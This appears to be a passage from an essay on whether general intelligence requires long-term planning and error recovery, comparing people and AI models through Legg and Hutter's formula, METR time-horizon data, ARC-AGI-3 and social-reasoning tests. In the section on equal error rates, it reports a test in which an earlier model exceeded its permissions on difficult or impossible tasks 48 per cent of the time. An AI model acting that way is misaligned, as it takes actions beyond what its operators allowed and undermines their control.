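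Suppose there are only two environments, each lasting two steps. In the potato garden, a gardener can eat the last potatoes now for a reward of 0.2, or plant them for a reward of 0.9 at the second step. In the berry garden, the gardener can eat the ripe berries now for 0.6, or leave them and get only 0.1 at the second step because birds will eat most of them. One gardener always takes the larger immediate reward, while another compares the totals over both steps. Suppose also that the potato garden has a complexity of 3 bits and the berry garden 2 bits, though real environments would need far more.

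| | Weight | Short-sighted gardener | Far-sighted gardener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potato garden | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Berry garden | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Score (weight × reward, added up) | | 0.175 | 0.2625 |

The gardener who plans ahead scores higher only because they plant the potatoes. This is why Legg and Hutter say in *Universal Intelligence* that planning, like reasoning and problem solving, is "implicit" in their definition.

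Legg and Hutter also refused to limit how far ahead an agent should look. One common method discounts a reward by a fixed percentage for each step of delay. At 5 per cent a step, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it comes ten steps later but only 0.004 if it comes a hundred steps later, so there is little point in planning more than about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter objected that every such limit is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They liked a rule under which an agent looks further ahead as it gets older, because people rarely seem to plan for more years than they have already lived. In the end they capped the total reward, which makes discounting unnecessary.

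Novelty also matters in the formula, because the agent isn't told which environment it is in. It has to use its observations and rewards to work out which actions succeed. Contextual reasoning matters less than one might expect, because describing an environment that contains other people probably takes a very long program. Every ten extra bits in the program divide the environment's weight by 1,024, so any one social environment would hardly affect the score.

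The formula poses a difficulty for the definitional view because it sets no minimum, so the short-sighted gardener's 0.175 is a lower score but not a failing one. Good planning can also count for less than other skills. If the far-sighted gardener is clumsy and gets only 0.2 from the berries, that gardener's score falls to 0.1625, below the short-sighted gardener's.

Defenders could add a minimum score, such as a typical adult's. But nobody can calculate that score, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. Even if the minimum were known, an agent might reach it without planning by doing well enough in environments that don't require it. Legg and Hutter describe intelligence as the *effect* of capacities and deny that it results from any specific set of them. The argument from success therefore shows that planning makes a mind more intelligent, other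 things being equal, but not that a mind must plan to be generally intelligent.

### Mistakes that people recover from

The remaining argument, a response to the record of human failure, is that people make mistakes within limits, notice many of them and recover, which is different from lacking the capacity.

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026), a lawyer in New Delhi, makes this point about planning. He lists 23 properties that general intelligence may need, including reasoning over periods of up to several decades. He acknowledges that people underestimate how long projects take and prefer small rewards now to larger ones later. But he says "these failures are bounded", and that institutions extend our collective reach across centuries through precedent and shared norms. He gives no evidence for the bounds, and treats long-term reasoning as one of 17 candidates that need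 further study. He also admits a risk of mistaking features of human minds for requirements for all minds, since humans are the only example available.

Some of the evidence on human performance supports him. Most of the thesis students were late, but nearly all of them finished. Friends and families usually clear up misunderstandings within seconds. E.V.R., who could spend hours unable to choose a restaurant, is an example of failure without such limits.

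Bakshi's point about institutions gives the definitional view less support. A court that follows a ruling from 1890 extends a society's reach over time, but its judges may be no better than anyone else at long-term planning.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also stress recovery from error in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, their reply to Chen and colleagues. They argue that general intelligence means robust, flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that good results on familiar tests aren't enough to show it. They give the example of pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, even among photographs they had never seen, though nobody concludes from this that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

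They also describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. Knowing when one might be wrong is part of keeping mistakes within limits.

Early definitions of AGI only partly support Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that robustness was part of the term's original meaning. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it several years before Legg thought of it independently. Gubrud wrote of systems that rival the human brain and can reason with general knowledge. Goertzel's book later described systems that solve complex problems "in a variety of contexts" and learn to solve new ones. Between them, these descriptions cover novelty and context, but neither mentions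 how reliably the system must succeed, and Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't require consistency either.

A more serious worry is that any failure could be excused as "bounded", since every failure has some limit. People also often don't notice their mistakes. The people who misread sarcastic emails mostly felt sure of their guesses, and many of Wason's participants defended their wrong choice of cards. People who know they usually finish late still make optimistic forecasts. If general intelligence required people to notice all their errors, the shortfall argument would refute that requirement too.

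Defenders can avoid this by asking whether people usually recover well enough to reach their goal, rather than how many mistakes they make. A student who hands in her thesis three weeks late has recovered, and so has Colin once Marta tells him she can stay until eight. Most people meet that standard in ordinary life, at least when they get feedback on their mistakes.

This standard also gives a reason to require some of each capacity. Someone whose usual method has stopped working needs novel problem solving to find another. Someone who has misunderstood a friend needs contextual reasoning to see that the friend meant something different. Someone whose plan is failing needs long-term planning to remember what the plan was for and make a new one that serves the same goal.

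The requirement is weakest for planning, because a goal needs to last only as long as its project. K.C. could recover from a bad move in a chess game, which lasts about an hour. To show that a mind must also be able to recover a plan that lasts months, defenders would have to explain why general intelligence must include projects that long.

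## One standard for people and machines

General intelligence has the same requirements for people and machines. This suggests that a fair standard would not disqualify a machine solely for a failure that doesn't disqualify a person, or qualify it for a success that wouldn't qualify a person.

The first part follows from the shortfall argument. If a student who hands in her thesis three weeks late is generally intelligent, general intelligence doesn't require meeting every deadline, so a machine that misses one may still have it. The second part is a warning to enthusiasts, because reciting a thousand digits of pi doesn't show that a person or a machine can do anything else.

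The principle is harder to apply to evidence. When an accountant gets a restaurant bill wrong, we don't doubt that she can add, because she does it correctly all day. If an unfamiliar machine gives the same wrong total, that may be the first thing we learn about it. The words "by itself" allow for this, since what else we know about the person or machine can make the same mistake more or less serious. The principle also doesn't imply that a success that would qualify a person must qualify a machine. Chollet says that a person's skill at chess is evidence of intelligence only because of how people acquire it.

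### Excuses for people and for machines

Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers already use a double standard. Psychologists infer competence from people's good performance and a lack of competence from their bad performance. With language models, Millière and Rathkopf say, researchers draw only the second inference. Either inference can be wrong, since a student may pass an exam by cheating or fail it because of nerves. But researchers who suspect a model of cheating when it succeeds seldom ask, when it fails, whether something other than a lack of competence was the cause.

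Giving people and models a test under different conditions can distort the comparison. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues compared how well people and models match a verb to a distant subject, as in "The keys that the man beside the cabinets holds are rusty." People did better, but they had received instructions, feedback and training for the task, and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had seen.

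A model can also fail because it is allowed too little computation before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf compare demanding an immediate answer to making a student do a sum in her head, and letting the model write out its steps to giving her pen and paper. They tried an experimental model that can repeat an internal calculation before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and who needs larger jars because something is too big. The model favoured "jars" with few repetitions, but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", with more.

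In other cases, a good method and a bad one both affect the answer. Researchers trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. The networks developed a general way to add, but memorised answers kept interfering with it until further training removed them.

These excuses are better than the one Cohen offered for people, because the failure disappeared when researchers changed the conditions. Other excuses are harder to judge. Language models could solve puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" at least as well as the average person, but they did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues blamed counting, which the models did badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf find Webb's explanation plausible. But a critic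 could reply that counting is part of the task, since people also have to keep track of positions in the new alphabet.

Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a model's success because the model used a method that people don't. A model that has learned a general way to add can add, even if people add differently. They accept that researchers have to start from human abilities, but they treat those abilities as a guide to what to look for rather than a list of requirements.

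None of this helps much when a model has to be reliable. If it gives a wrong answer because two methods interfered with each other, it may be competent, but the answer is still wrong.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect machines to combine abilities beyond any person's with errors that few people would make. They call this "strange" intelligence, in contrast to the "familiar" intelligence of people. For example, an image program may recognise objects in a huge range of conditions and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle.

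Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that programs fooled by subtly altered pictures were responding consistently to features that people can't see. Optical illusions similarly make people misjudge things that another kind of mind might find obvious. Critics treat the programs' mistakes as proof that they never understood what they were looking at, but nobody concludes from optical illusions that people lack general intelligence.

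On this view, high scores also prove little. Solving IQ puzzles may go with a wider set of abilities in people, but that finding applies only to humans. Language models can beat the human average on IQ tests, but we can't infer that they have the other abilities a person with that score would usually have.

This makes the fairness principle incomplete. An adult who mistook a strawberry for a poodle would probably have other cognitive impairments, because in people such mistakes seldom occur alone. A machine may make the same mistake without having wider problems. Some failures that would be alarming in a person are therefore only weak evidence that a machine lacks general intelligence, even though the standard is the same for both.

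The comparison with illusions is limited, however, because someone who sees two equal lines as unequal can measure them and accept the result. Before treating the strawberry mistake as the same kind of error, we would want to know whether the program has any way of discovering it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think that general intelligence comes in degrees, depending on the range of goals a system can achieve and the range of settings in which it can achieve them. Any formula that combined a system's strengths and weaknesses into one score would be arbitrary, because an equally plausible formula would give a very different score. If they are right, whether a year-long project counts depends on which goals and settings we care about.

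### Does unevenness count against generality?

Hassabis draws the opposite conclusion from the same odd errors. He thinks a system that wins olympiad medals but makes mistakes in elementary maths lacks something a general intelligence would have.

Uneven abilities alone don't make a machine less general. If a machine matched a typical adult at every task and then improved enormously at mathematics, its abilities would be much more uneven but no less general. Generality depends on how many things a mind does badly and how badly it does them, and a strength in one area doesn't make a weakness in another any worse.

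Hassabis's more specific complaint was about a system that gets a problem wrong when someone rephrases it. People do that too, as Wason's puzzle showed when envelopes replaced the cards. If general intelligence required that wording never affect performance, nearly everyone would be excluded.

But unevenness does affect what we can assume. We needn't check whether a maths olympiad medallist can work out a percentage, because among people the harder skill almost guarantees the easier one. We do have to check a machine, because it can do well at one task and badly at a related one. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on the research tasks that its staff give to AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training,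 but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing complex code for a training run.

### Equal error rates, different errors

Suppose a bookkeeper and a program each put one invoice in ten in the wrong category. The bookkeeper's errors come from lapses of attention, so they fall on different invoices each time. If she goes through the pile twice and looks again wherever her answers differ, she will miss only the invoices she got wrong both times, about one in a hundred. The program gets every invoice in a foreign currency wrong. It will make the same mistakes on a second pass, so comparing the two passes won't reveal any.

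Asking more people helps for the same reason. If three bookkeepers each make independent errors on a tenth of the invoices, a majority of them will be wrong on about 3 per cent. Three copies of the program will all make the same errors, so the majority will still be wrong on 10 per cent.

Real systems are somewhere between the two. METR has models attempt each of its software tasks six times. On tasks that take an expert 1.5 to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate was therefore close to half, but on most of these tasks a second attempt would have had the same result as the first.

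A single error rate also doesn't show what a system does when it can't succeed. Some of METR's contractors gave up, which does little harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI normally adds, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A model that gives up and a model that exceeds its permissions have both failed the task, but we would much rather use the first.

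People, like machines, make errors that recur, go unnoticed and are widely shared. Almost everyone is too optimistic about deadlines, and remains so throughout life despite experience. Most readers who misjudged the tone of an email felt sure they were right. If errors like these ruled out general intelligence, people wouldn't have it either.

Errors shared by every copy are mainly a reason for caution about relying on machines. A mistake that a million copies make at once can do far more harm than one bookkeeper's mistake, but the number of copies doesn't change how intelligent each one is. Recurring errors matter more to the question of intelligence. The bookkeeper who learns about the foreign invoices will get the next one right, whereas a program that its developer has frozen may need the same correction every morning. This is Hassabis's complaint about continual learning, and it is fair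 if the machine has no other way to retain the correction. If the machine can write the rule in a file and consult it, it is doing what Otto does with his notebook, and anyone who gives Otto credit for that should give the machine credit too.

### Problems that nobody has solved before

When ARC-AGI-3, the set of games in which players have to discover both the rules and the aim, came out in March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent, according to OpenAI. The score depends on using few actions compared with people, who often failed to finish even the public games. The objection that machines can't cope with unfamiliar games of this kind was reasonable in the spring, but it no longer holds.

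Chollet's question about how a skill was acquired still applies. Somebody who had played thousands of similar games would find the next one less novel, and a developer can give a model that much practice. The score is therefore better evidence of how well a model plays these games than of whether it could work out how to drain a washing machine.

Practice is a much less convincing explanation of what OpenAI's models did in mathematics. In October 2026, they proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to turn round, in every dimension. People had previously settled it only up to three dimensions. OpenAI published the proof along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Nobody had proved the local smoothing conjecture before, so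 the models can't have copied the proof.

No one can still claim that machines only repeat what people already know. But Hassabis demands the highest creativity, and he contrasted solving a difficult equation with coming up with a new theory. A proof of an old conjecture, however hard, doesn't meet that demand, because a mathematician had already posed the problem.

Machines are weaker at deciding what is worth doing. METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes open-ended tasks for this reason. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 were "borderline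 above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This limits what the models can do for METR, but it is hardly evidence against general intelligence, because very few people could design a test that METR would use.

### Reading people

An experiment that James Strachan and colleagues published in 2024 illustrates both parts of the fairness principle. They gave tests of social understanding to several language models and 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding hints and false beliefs, but it did badly at spotting a faux pas. It could say that a remark was hurtful, but it wouldn't say whether the speaker had known this. When the researchers asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not, it answered correctly, so its low score had concealed an ability. Another model, Llama 2, had beaten people on the same stories without having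 that ability, mainly because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, regardless of the story.

Newer models have done better on written tests. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six models five tests of emotional intelligence designed for people. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the people who took the tests during their development. As with the tests that Ying and colleagues checked, a high score may partly reflect knowing the conventional answer.

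Conversation is a harder test, because nobody can write the answers in advance. Also in 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and then say which was which. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular personality, people picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. The model evidently followed the conversation well enough to reply plausibly. But fooling people for five minutes doesn't show much more than that, because people are bad at spotting lies, and we wouldn't credit a human impostor with understanding others for doing the same.

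These results largely refute the objection that machines can't work out what someone in a story believes or means. They are much less informative about people who know each other. The man who invited his colleague to dinner understood her answer because she had said the same thing twice the month before. A short story or a chat between strangers can't test whether a machine would learn that about her. Models also still do worse than people at some kinds of judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though that task is more like marking an essay than understanding a friend.

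### Planning, from hours to a working week

In February 2026 Hassabis said that AI systems could plan over the short term but not over years. Since then, AI systems have become able to finish longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks the best models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had to add much longer tasks to measure this, and most of its figures for how long people take to complete the tasks in the new collection are estimates.

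METR leaves out failed human attempts when it measures a task's length, which makes machines look slightly worse than they are. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, reanalysed the older data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that counting the failures would raise the machines' time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent but barely change the doubling time.

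Results from everyday work are less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working without help, completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

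The investor Ramez Naam (2026) thinks such figures discredit the famous trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses the companies' own data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, which is about 16 minutes for OpenAI's agents and nine for Google's. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam has a good case that tidy tests with checkable answers exaggerate how well agents do at ordinary research.

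But the fairness principle requires asking how people would do at the same level of reliability. On the curve METR fitted to its human experts, they succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. This figure is certainly too low, because METR's pay scheme encouraged people to give up. The experts were also doing different tasks from OpenAI's agents. Still, we wouldn't infer from it that software engineers can't plan beyond seven minutes, so we can't draw the same kind of conclusion about machines from Naam's figures. To do that, we would need to know how often OpenAI's researchers finish the same tasks.

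### Work that lasts months

Part of Hassabis's objection still stands, because none of these results shows a machine pursuing one goal for months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) described agents that could carry out well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction, while people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from a working week to METR's working month of 167 hours in about seven months, and to a working year in about twenty. There are reasons to doubt that growth would stay this steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for them. Extending the horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore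 much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and so appear as equal steps on METR's chart.

A longer time horizon also isn't quite the same as planning further ahead. METR measures how long a task would take a person, and the agents it tests are typically several times faster. A machine that does a week's work in an afternoon has managed a large and complicated task, but it hasn't had to maintain a plan through a week of changing circumstances. A large quantity of work isn't the same as a long plan either. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

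Some projects take months however fast the worker is, because they depend on events the worker can't hurry. The bookkeeping exam is in June, for example, and a child may fall ill in March. To see whether a machine can plan on that scale, researchers would have to give it such a project and wait. A fair test would allow it the supports that students have, including a calendar, notes and reminders from a tutor, and would count a thesis that arrived three weeks late as finished. If the machine failed even then, it would have failed at something most people who start a degree manage, and it would be in much the same position as K.C., the chess player with amnesia.
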